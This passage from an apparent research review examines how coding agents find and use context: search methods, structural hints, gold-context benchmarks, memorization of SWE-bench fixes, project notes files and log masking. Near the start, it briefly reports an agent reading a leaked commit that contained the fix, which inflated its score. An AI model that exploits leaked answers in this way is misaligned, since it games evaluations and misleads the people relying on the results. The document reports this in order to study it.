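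This test measures only localization because nobody ran the patches, and an agent that succeeds on 13 of 96 tasks may be too weak to benefit from a better tool. The averages also don't show that the better search method depended on the task description. The agent was more likely to edit at least one correct file with embeddings when the description contained few rare words, and with BM25 when it contained many.

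In an earlier version of the experiment, the repositories still contained their later history, and in 8 of 30 runs the agent with a shell read the commit that fixed the problem. It appeared to find the right files in 10 of the 30 tasks, compared with 5 for BM25. After Xue and colleagues removed the history, the agent with a shell found them in 4 tasks and the result for BM25 stayed at 5, so the shell's apparent advantage had come entirely from the leaked history.

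If a company wants to limit what an agent can learn, removing a search index while leaving the files readable would probably achieve little, because the agent would use grep instead.

### Structural hints and short previews

Text search doesn't show how the parts of a program are connected. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added that information to the code as comments. Their program, CodeAnchor, analyzes a repository in advance and writes a comment above each function, such as "used by: fetch, lang_stats, update_catalogs". The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.1-Codex, received no instructions about the comments and came across them while reading the code.

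With the notes, the agent's first five guesses included every function that needed changing on 85.4% of 274 SWE-bench Lite issues, up from 83.2% without them. The agent made 33.7 tool calls per issue instead of 35.3, but used about 10% more input tokens because the notes take up space. Its score also varied less between runs, with the standard deviation across ten runs on 50 issues falling from 4.3 to 2.2 percentage points. More detailed notes, for example about settings and how data moves, used still more tokens and didn't improve the result on these issues.

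Without the notes, Codex used roughly 12,000 input tokens per tool call to locate the code for an issue, which is consistent with the finding that agents work with little context. The total per issue was much larger, an average of 406,000 input tokens, because it covers about 35 calls and includes all the resent text.

Lin and colleagues tested whether better localization led to more repairs on the 80 issues in SWE-bench Verified where the notes had changed the agent's top five guesses. A separate repair agent resolved 38 of these issues using the guesses made without notes and 48 using the guesses made with notes. If the notes made no difference to the other 420 issues, the overall gain is about 2 percentage points.

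*SWE-Adept* (He and Roy, 2026) tested how much code an agent needs to see while it is still searching. In one version, each search returned the full source of the matching functions. In the other, it returned short previews showing each function's name, its arguments and the places where it calls other functions. The agent used these previews to make a shortlist, and read the full source of only the shortlisted functions. The table shows how often the agent's top five guesses included every function that needed to be changed.

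| Model and benchmark | Full source (%) | Previews first (%) | Tokens, full source | Tokens, previews first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Lite | 69.3 | 70.8 | 218,000 | 197,000 |
| GPT-5.2, Pro | 45.0 | 46.0 | 316,000 | 252,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Lite | 87.2 | 87.8 | 393,000 | 348,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pro | 62.0 | 63.3 | 502,000 | 427,000 |

Previews cut token use by 10% to 20% with no loss of accuracy. The accuracy gains of around one point are too small to mean much, and some of them may come from the extra filtering step. The agent still needed access to the source code, because it read the shortlisted functions in full before giving its final answer.

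The two studies had different results for agents that navigate a map of the program's structure. Lin and colleagues found that LocAgent, one such agent, identified all the functions for 59.5% of the Lite issues, far behind Codex with plain text search at 83.2%. He and Roy found LocAgent slightly ahead of SWE-agent, which has no such map, at 64.6% to 60.0% with GPT-5.2 and 81.8% to 78.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results suggest that a structural map isn't decisive either way. In He and Roy's comparison, changing the model moved both agents' scores by 17 to 19 points, while the agents differed by only 3 to 5 points on the same model.

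Searching repeatedly makes a large difference compared with a single ranking. He and Roy tested two embedding models without an agent, and the better one identified all the right functions for 50.0% of the Lite issues. But once an agent can search for itself, improving the search adds fewer repairs than you would expect from the localization scores. When He and Roy replaced SWE-Adept's search stage with SWE-agent's, the resolve rate with Claude fell from 71.3% to 69.0% on Lite and from 45.0% to 43.3% on Pro, although SWE-agent on its own had been 8 to 9 points worse at finding the right functions.

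## What agents read on real repositories, and what they already remember

Once agents can search for themselves, giving them better search leads to few additional repairs, so what an agent reads may be only loosely linked to whether it succeeds. Researchers can study this link by comparing what agents read in ordinary runs with the results, without changing what the agents see. Such studies use real repositories and can be very large. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 runs and finds that agents with nearly equal success can work in consistently different ways.

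The weakness of this design is that reading and success can be correlated without one causing the other. Hard issues make agents read more and fail more often. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), every model usually had a point past which opening more files was a sign that it was struggling.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing 19 agents on the same 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Earlier studies had found that longer runs fail more often, but in this comparison the successful runs on any given issue tended to be longer. Agents that gathered context before editing and did more testing also succeeded more often. But these habits varied by agent and hardly by issue, so the agents that gathered context first may simply have had stronger models.

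Finding the right file was often not enough to resolve an issue. There were 55 issues that no agent resolved, and 12 of them needed at most ten changes in a single file. The best agent on each of these 12 found that file, and in ten cases edited it, but still got the repair wrong.

### Comparing what agents read with what a fix needs

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measures reading in more detail. It has 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers took them from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar benchmarks, and favored issues that few agents had resolved or whose fixes touch several distant files. Experienced developers then marked the code needed for each fix, which the researchers call the gold context:

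1. An annotator starts from the official fix and traces the code connected to it, such as the functions it calls and the classes it builds on.
2. GPT-5 tries to write a patch using only the marked code. If at least one of several attempts passes the official tests, the code counts as sufficient.
3. A second annotator cuts anything that looks unnecessary, and the two agree on a final version. If GPT-5 fails, up to two more annotators try, and the three then settle on a version together.

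The gold context averages about 460 lines per issue, across four files and 20 classes and functions. That is much more than the roughly four segments Jia and colleagues found necessary in their compression experiment. ContextBench has harder issues, but its annotators also used judgment to decide what code to cut and didn't test whether a repair would fail without each remaining piece. An agent that misses part of the gold context may therefore still have everything it needs.

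Suppose the gold context for an issue is 100 lines, and an agent reads 200 lines, including 60 of those 100.

Recall = 60 / 100 = 60%

Precision = 60 / 200 = 30%

Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent read, and precision is the share of what it read that was needed. A combined score called F1 is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 40%

The researchers tested four models on 500 of the issues using mini-SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model work by running ordinary shell commands. All figures are percentages.

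| Model | Recall (lines) | Precision (lines) | Usage drop | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 19.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 17.9 | 47.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 36.4 |

The two models with the highest recall also resolved the most issues, and the researchers conclude that recall predicts success. Four models are too few to establish this, and a stronger model would probably both find more code and write better patches. Gemini also resolved over a third of the issues after reading, on average, less than a third of the marked lines.

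Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. The usage drop compares this list with the code the agent found during its run. Gemini and Devstral left out far more of what they had found than the other two agents did, and the researchers think this probably explains their lower success. However, the list is self-reported, and an agent may rely on a function without listing it.

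The researchers also ran GPT-5 in five harnesses:

| Harness | How it finds code | F1 (files) | Recall (lines, %) | Precision (lines, %) | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands | 0.634 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
| SWE-agent | Special file tools | 0.544 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands | Special file tools | 0.463 | 47.2 | 20.3 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus | Map of the code's structure | 0.403 | 58.4 | 19.5 | 51.2 |
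| Agentless | Embeddings | 0.390 | 46.1 | 31.8 | 45.2 |

The plain shell was best at finding the right files, and the researchers suggest that the more elaborate harnesses are over-engineered. But three of those harnesses resolved slightly more issues than the shell. Prometheus resolved the most, even though over 80% of the lines it read were outside the gold context. Gaps of two to four points on 500 issues could be due to chance, so the table mainly shows that agents can read very different code and still resolve a similar number of issues.

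### Recent reading did not predict success

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* includes a more specific test, which measures what share of a file's neighbors an agent had read shortly before editing it. A file's neighbors are the files it imports and the files that import it, so an agent that had read three of four neighbors would score 75%. Four combinations of model and harness attempted 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and 122 of the runs left a usable record with more than one edit.

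The reading score was about as good as a coin toss at separating successful runs from failed ones. Its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, was about 0.49. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1.

An earlier version of the score had an AUC above 0.92, but one of its components depended on how the run ended, so the score was partly based on the outcome it was meant to predict. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed that component, and they no longer claim that the score predicts success on SWE-bench.

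The null result may be due to import links being a poor guide to what an edit needs. In repositories the researchers built themselves, import links captured only 40% of the real dependencies, although the researchers had deliberately included some that no import would reveal. The record also misses edits that an agent makes by writing and running a script.

The other possible reason is memorization. A model may not read a file it remembers from training, and the score would still count that file as missing. The researchers say their result is compatible with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

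### What models remember about SWE-bench

There is direct evidence that models know these repositories. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. The models were right up to 76% of the time. Some of those answers came from inference rather than memory, since a bug report often mentions the affected part of the program.

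OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because models remembered the fixes themselves. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter might have been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", and then added it.

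OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix, including its line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from code that a fix had removed. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The test shows that the models can recall some fixes when pressed, but it doesn't measure how many of their ordinary successes depend on recall.

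Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorization in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from it.

### Disguising familiar repositories

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much this familiarity helps. They first showed a model each issue a little at a time, without the repository, and human experts checked its responses for details it could not have gotten from the prompt. Every model they tested showed clear signs of remembering more than 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%.

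They then disguised the repositories in four ways without changing what the code does:

- They reworded the issue.
- They renamed files, functions and classes. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated the agent's commands back to the real names and translated the output into the new ones.
- They changed the order of functions and classes within the files that the fix edits.
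- They rewrote the code around the fix in a different style, leaving the bug in place.

The table shows the resolve rate in percent and the average number of actions per issue.

| Model | Resolved, original | Resolved, renamed only | Resolved, all four changes | Actions, original | Actions, all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
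| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | 42.3 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorization, so its 14.4-point fall isn't comparable with the others. Renaming accounts for most or all of the fall in the other three models. Rewording the issue had no effect on the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by two points.

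But names also carry meaning. A model that had never seen Django would still learn more from `QuerySet` than from `LedgerSuite`. To separate this effect from memory, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 110 issues that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, which they take as evidence that the disguise doesn't make the issues harder in themselves.

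That check is useful but weak, because the score amounts to only 19 solved issues. If the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and random variation could hide a loss of that size. The disguise also still increased the number of actions by 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. Familiarity probably explains much of the fall in the table, but the experiment can't show exactly how much.

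The two models for which Chen and colleagues give a breakdown spent more than 80% of their additional actions exploring the repository. On one Django issue, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, and submitted the same patch both times. The agent could make up for what it no longer recognized by reading the code, all of which was still available.

### Setting aside fixes that a model has seen

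*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) excludes issues whose fixes were probably in a model's training data. It first gives the model the beginning of code that recurs in a repository and checks whether the model can supply rare words that are hard to guess. If the model succeeds often enough, the repository was probably in its training data. The method then checks whether the fix was still in the repository on the model's training cutoff date. On three models with public training data, the method identified previously seen fixes in SWE-bench Verified with an AUC above 0.9.

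The table compares how each model's best submission did on all 500 issues and on the issues that remained, which Wu and colleagues call clean.

| Model | Release | Resolved, all issues (%) | Resolved, clean issues (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2 | 33.3 | 29.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 63.2 | 53.9 | 14.7 |
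| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8 | 74.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 10.3 |

Newer models seem to depend less on having seen the fix. But scores on clean issues also drop partly because those issues are harder. For Doubao-Seed, 14% of the clean issues would take a developer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. If the model had done equally well on clean and other issues of the same difficulty, its score would still have fallen to about 76.3%, so difficulty accounts for more than half of the observed drop. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 19.9%, which leaves most of its drop unexplained by difficulty.

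Wu and colleagues also report that the scores of the ten best submissions fell by more than 20% on the one-to-four-hour issues. Only 21 to 25 of those issues were clean, so one issue changes a score by four or five percentage points.

The clean issues also come from familiar code. In the first stage, Wu and colleagues found that every closed model's training data included every repository in both benchmarks they studied. Excluding an issue therefore rules out memory of one fix, but not memory of the rest of Django or SymPy, which a model could use instead of reading the code. They also have some evidence that such memory helps. On the code completion benchmark RepoBench, models' exact match rate was up to 60% higher for repositories they had seen in training.

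Remembering a fix doesn't guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 issues that all ten top submissions failed even though the fix was probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the main problem was that the model looked for the bug in the wrong place.

Some issues reveal the fix, so an agent can solve them without remembering it. Researchers had noticed this problem in the original SWE-bench by 2024. All ten submissions resolved 61 issues whose fixes the models had probably not seen, and 21 of those issues contain a hint at the solution. In one bug report for Flask, a Python web framework, the reporter complains that the program accepts an empty name and suggests raising a `ValueError`, which is what the official fix does.

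### Private and new code

A model's memory can make up for a hidden file in a well-known public repository, but not in a company's private software. Experiments on SWE-bench therefore probably understate how much agents depend on context in private code.

Most of the direct evidence for this comes from artificial cases, such as the renamed version of Pydantic, on which models working from memory passed far fewer tests. *Skip the Compressor* provides the closest evidence from real projects. When the prompt contained no code, models failed on nearly all the recent issues it tested. But recent issues can come from old repositories, so the models may still have known much of the code.

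None of these studies measured how much more an agent loses on private code than on well-known code when a file is hidden, so the size of the difference is still a guess. Measuring it would require hiding the same kind of file in both kinds of repository, on issues of similar difficulty, and comparing how far the agent's success fell. Comparing scores on the private and public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro wouldn't settle the question, because those tasks also differ in difficulty.

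## Project notes, earlier fixes and the agent's own run log

A model can't rely on memory when it works on company code it has never seen, but the company can write down what a newcomer would need to know. This usually goes in a file called AGENTS.md (CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's Claude Code) in the repository's main folder. The file typically contains an overview of the project, the commands for building and testing it, and style rules. Over 60,000 public repositories have one, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Many harnesses also have a command that has the agent write the file.

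Coding agents can also use logs or summaries of earlier fixes in the same project, and the running log of their current task. Researchers have tested all of these records by adding or removing them.

### Notes written for agents

Gloaguen and colleagues gave four agents the same tasks with and without a file of project notes for agents. Three hundred tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no such file, so each agent generated one. Another 138 came from 12 less familiar Python repositories whose developers had already added one, so the study could compare the developers' notes, generated notes and no notes. The rest of each project's code and documentation stayed in place throughout.

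| Notes supplied | Tasks | Change in success (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, SWE-bench Lite | 300 | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated, less familiar repositories | 138 | −2.0 | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developer-written, less familiar repositories | 138 | +2.4 | 0.21 | +19% |

All the changes are averages over the four agents, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a smaller GPT-5.1 model and a small Qwen model. None of the changes in success is statistically significant. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about 4 points (p = 0.04), but this was one of four comparisons, so the evidence is fairly weak. The evidence for the rise in cost is much stronger.

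The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from developer-written notes. A gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6.

The agents followed the notes. When a notes file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Agents with notes also cost more to run because they ran more tests and read more files. GPT-5.2, for example, used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite when it had notes.

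The notes didn't help agents find the relevant code faster. Eight of the 12 developer-written notes files include an overview of the code, as do nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. But agents with notes took about as many steps as agents without them to reach a file that the real fix had changed. The small GPT-5.1 model took more steps with notes, partly because it kept searching for them and rereading them when they were already in its context.

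Giving an agent an overview has little effect because it can learn most of the same information by listing a folder or running a search. Pasting in definitions had similarly little effect in the billing example.

Notes may be somewhat more useful than these results suggest. Many of the original issues in the 12 repositories were too vague to grade, so a model rewrote them as detailed specifications. These may have included information an agent would otherwise have learned from the notes. The tests also check only whether the program works, so a patch that ignores the project's naming rules gets the same score as one that follows them.

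*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with more repetition, using 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17 tasks and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 288 graded runs in total.

| Notes supplied | Claude Code, runs passed (%) | Codex, runs passed (%) |
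|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Separate pages to open when needed | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The notes made no measurable difference. Khatri estimates that any effect on correctness is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. But these limits come from resampling the same few tasks, most of which the agents passed or failed every time, with or without notes. A simulation in the same paper is a better guide to what the experiment could detect. The experiment would have detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The null result is weak evidence by itself, although it agrees with the larger study.

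The individual failures help explain why the notes made so little difference. Khatri looked at runs that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent had to make Google's Firebase library refresh a login token proactively, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. A general guide to the project would be unlikely to prevent such a poor design choice. Khatri then reran the two near misses that seemed most closely related to project conventions, and neither form of the notes led an agent to pass a task it had been failing.

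Claude Code may have saved time because the notes for opshin, a compiler, include a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. It ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without notes, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the separate page. The average attempt time fell from about 45 minutes to 34 with either form of notes. These results come from only five tasks and could be chance, and Codex's times didn't change. Still, notes should be useful for facts like this, because an agent without them has to run the suite for 20 minutes to find out.

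### When notes and code disagree

Notes have a much larger effect when an agent must choose between two ways of writing code that both work. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* includes an experiment on ten such choices, such as whether to store money as whole cents or decimal fractions and whether to include a time zone in timestamps. The researchers built a small repository and gave the agent 12 tasks, one at a time. They ran ten trials per condition and counted how often the new code used the better form.

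| What the repository contained | Decisions | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A written standard and code that both used the better form | 1,125 | 100% |
| Code that used the better form, but no standard | 1,065 | 33% |
| Code that used the better form, and a standard that required the worse one | 1,195 | 0% |

Withholding the correct standard caused a 67-point drop, far more than notes have ever added to a resolve rate. The difference probably comes from the feedback an agent gets. An agent that opens the wrong file soon notices, and one that calls a missing function gets an error. An agent that stores money as decimal fractions may get no error, so it has only the notes, the existing code and its own habits to go on. The existing code used the better form and the agent could read it, yet it had surprisingly little influence.

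A related experiment tested agents on repositories where four or ten of the standard's rules contradicted the code. In all 39 trials, across two harnesses, the agents followed the standard on every contested point. They did this even when it required worse code, so they weren't just writing what they already considered good practice.

The agents may have followed the standard so closely because the task instructions apparently told them to reread it before each task. A file that nobody mentions might have less influence on them. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a document's authority from the effect of stating a rule in words.

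The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. That holds for their test file, which was wrong on every point measured. A real file is more likely to have a few obsolete rules among many good ones, and deleting it would lose the good ones too. Correcting the obsolete rules would be better, especially since agents appear to follow whatever the file contains.

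### Earlier fixes in the same project

Bugs in a project are often related, so a record of one repair might help with the next. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE Context Bench* with 1,100 issues from three versions of SWE-bench and 376 related tasks. They found the related tasks by following links between issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). They logged Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 attempting each original issue and kept the failed attempts, so some of the earlier fixes don't work.

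The most detailed comparison used 99 of the related tasks, again with Sonnet 4.5. In some conditions the agent searched the records itself, and in others the researchers gave it the record of the related issue.

| Record of earlier work | Tasks resolved | Resolve rate (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 99 | 26.3 | $0.79 |
| Full logs, agent searches | 26 of 99 | 26.3 | $0.98 |
| Full log of the related issue | 27 of 99 | 27.3 | $0.77 |
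| Summaries, agent searches | 22 of 99 | 22.2 | $0.91 |
| Summary of the related issue | 34 of 99 | 34.3 | $0.85 |

Each summary was the last paragraph of the log and averaged 217 tokens, compared with about 25,600 for the whole log. The agent resolved seven fewer tasks with the full log than with the summary, even though the log contained everything in the summary. Much as in the experiments with long prompts, the extra text seems to have made the useful part harder to use.

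When the agent searched for records itself, it usually picked the wrong one. It found the related issue's summary in 36% of the tasks and that issue's full log in only 18%. A wrong summary could mislead the agent, although the fall from 26 tasks to 22 is small enough to be due to chance.

A gain of eight tasks could also be partly luck. When Zhu and colleagues gave five agents the correct summaries on all 376 related tasks, every agent improved, but by less:

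| Model | No record (%) | Correct summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 18.4 | 19.4 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 19.7 | 22.1 |

The average gain is 2.8 points. With the summaries, three models got better at finding the right files and two got worse. The summaries may have helped agents understand the cause of the bug or choose a repair, but the experiment doesn't show which.

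Even this modest gain may be more than an agent would get in everyday work. In at least 113 of the 376 related tasks, a single pull request resolved both the related issue and the original one, so the record describes an attempt at nearly the same change. Developers will rarely have such a close precedent, and when they do, nobody will have marked it for the agent.

Software for storing and searching an agent's memories gave mixed results. Zhu and colleagues tested four such products, which retrieved a record of the related issue on 39% to 73% of the 99 tasks. The paper gives resolve rates for three of them, which were 24%, 29% and 30%, compared with 26% with no record and 34% with the correct summary. All three lowered the average cost, from $0.79 to between $0.53 and $0.62. Research agents have a similar problem selecting which earlier experiments to use.

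### Masking old output

Within a single task, the log that the harness resends at every turn keeps growing. Most of it is command output, such as the contents of files and the results of tests. This output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, according to Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*. They tested observation masking, a simple way to shorten the log by leaving out old output:

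1. Before each call to the model, the harness counts back a fixed number of turns, ten in the main experiment.
2. It keeps the output from those ten turns and replaces each older output with a short note that some lines have been left out.
3. It keeps the task description and all the earlier reasoning and commands.

At turn 25, for example, the model's context contains the full output of turns 15 to 24 and placeholders for turns 1 to 14. If the model opened a file in turn 6, the context still includes that action but not the file's contents.

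The main alternative is compaction, in which a model summarizes the older turns. On SWE-bench Verified, Lindenbauer and colleagues compared both methods with keeping the whole log. For compaction, their harness waited until 31 turns had accumulated, then replaced the oldest 21 with a summary and kept the last ten in full. The table gives resolve rates in percent and the average cost per issue.

| Model | Whole log | Old output masked | Older turns summarized |
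|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |

Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five setups. It also changed the resolve rate by less than 3 points in four of them. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned on, which lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. The paper marks both losses as significant, although it concludes that overall neither method significantly reduces performance. Some agents may therefore depend on their older output more than the averages suggest.

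Summaries also led to longer runs in some setups. Gemini without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. The researchers suggest that a summary can hide signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop.

The right number of turns to keep depends on the harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues tried masking in OpenHands on 50 issues, keeping ten turns of output made performance much worse, while keeping 58 matched the results with summaries. They think this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts at a command in the log, so ten turns contain less useful output than in SWE-agent, which removes retries caused by syntax errors.

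Keeping everything can also cause problems in long runs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Context as a Tool*, trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and changed how many steps they could take on SWE-bench Verified:

| How the agent handled its log | Up to 150 steps (%) | Up to 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 53.2 | 48.8 |
| Summarized automatically when the log got long | 54.2 | 53.8 |
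| Decided for itself when to summarize | 54.8 | 57.8 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall from 53.2% to 48.8% to a full context window. They trained the final model with a window of about 65,000 tokens, so a model with a million-token window might reach this point much later or not at all. Ordinary variation between runs can also produce a difference of this size. The agent that decided when to summarize was specially trained for that, so its lead doesn't come only from its shorter log.

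### Deleting old reasoning

Observation masking keeps the agent's reasoning and removes old output. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleting the model's reasoning from the log after each step but keeping its commands and their output. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and attempted 80 tasks from WorkBuddyBench, which covers four kinds of computer work. Its average score rose from 0.627 to 0.718 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it used 63% fewer tokens.

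Coding tasks had almost no part in that improvement. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100, with 20 tasks of each type.

| Type of task | Reasoning kept | All earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| Office | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Security | 44.2 | 67.4 |
| Web | 58.5 | 68.5 |

The jump in the security score is also hard to interpret. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning raised the score by 20 points, nearly as much as deleting all of it. The original score may have been unusually low for some unrelated reason.

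Wang and colleagues also developed a more selective method, which splits the reasoning into blocks and deletes the 80% that a smaller model finds most predictable. On the full benchmark of 260 tasks, this raised the average score from 69.9 to 71.8, but the score on the 80 coding tasks fell from 77.0 to 70.6. Old reasoning may therefore matter more for coding than the first experiment suggests, although the scores in these experiments vary too much to be sure.

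The researchers' explanation is that an agent no longer needs its earlier reasoning once the result exists somewhere else. Before an agent edits a file, its plan may exist only in its reasoning. Afterward, it can read most of its decisions in the code. To test this, Wang and colleagues restarted agents from fixed points in a task. Keeping only the latest reasoning scored the same as keeping all of it (0.872), while deleting only the latest reasoning lowered the score to 0.760. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing the later reasoning made no difference.

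### Why hiding old text is not the same as denying access

In another test, Wang and colleagues hid an error message that the agent had already seen. The agent ran another command and got the same error again, whereas it went straight to editing the code when the message stayed in the log. Agents can usually recover masked output in this way, by reopening a file or rerunning a test. Masking experiments therefore measure how long information has to stay in the context, and a small drop in performance doesn't show that the agent didn't need the information.

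An agent that loses part of its history has to do extra work to recover the information. In a comparison on 40 WorkBuddyBench tasks, a very short sliding window, which keeps only the most recent part of the history, lowered the average score from 67.5 to 56.4 and raised token use by 56%. A window four times as long scored 68.7. With the shortest window, the agent probably spent many of the additional tokens finding things it had already found. Without access to the files, it could not recover that information.

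## Rebuilding research code with functions or descriptions missing

When code is missing from a repository, an agent has to recreate it from what is left. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) tested how well research agents can do this in *From Reproduction to Replication*. For their benchmark, AutoExperiment, they deleted functions from the code behind published machine-learning papers and had agents restore the functions and reproduce the results.

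### Deleting functions from a paper's code

AutoExperiment covers four papers and 85 functions from their public code. The functions average 26 lines, and the experiments crash without them. Each task has four steps:

1. The researchers choose n functions from one paper and replace the working part of each with an error.
2. The agent receives the rest of the code, the text of the paper without its numerical results, and a command that runs the experiments.
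3. The agent writes the missing functions, runs the command, fixes any crashes and reports the results.
4. The agent passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

In one task, the missing function calculates how much to penalize an image classifier for relying on parts of a picture outside the object it is supposed to recognize. The paper gives the formula, and the file with the gap contains several similar penalties. GPT-4o read both before writing its version. It could test whether its code crashed, but not whether the results were right.

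The table shows how often agents passed with one and with two functions missing. The last column is the calculated pass rate for two missing functions if an agent's success on one were independent of its success on the other.

| Model | One missing (%) | Two missing (%) | Two missing, if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
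| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

With five functions missing, most models almost never passed.

### Two functions to write, or less code to read?

Kim and colleagues take this steep drop as evidence that the job gets much harder as it approaches writing all the code from scratch. But an agent with two functions to write has two chances to fail, and one mistake is enough to fail the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, independence gives

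P(both right) = 0.365 × 0.365 ≈ 13.3%

The pass rate would therefore fall from 36.5% to 13.3% even if the second function contained nothing that helped with the first. This accounts for 23 of the 27 percentage points that Claude lost. With five functions, the same calculation gives 0.6%, so the near-zero rates are unsurprising too.

All four models did worse than the calculation predicts, so the loss of context may do some further harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 9 of the 94 two-function tasks, compared with the 12 or 13 expected if success on each function were independent, but that gap could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini passed two when about seven were expected, which is less likely to be chance. However, agents had the same limits of 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 regardless of how many functions they had to write. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs cost $0.90 on average, so the budget may well have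 cut some of them short.

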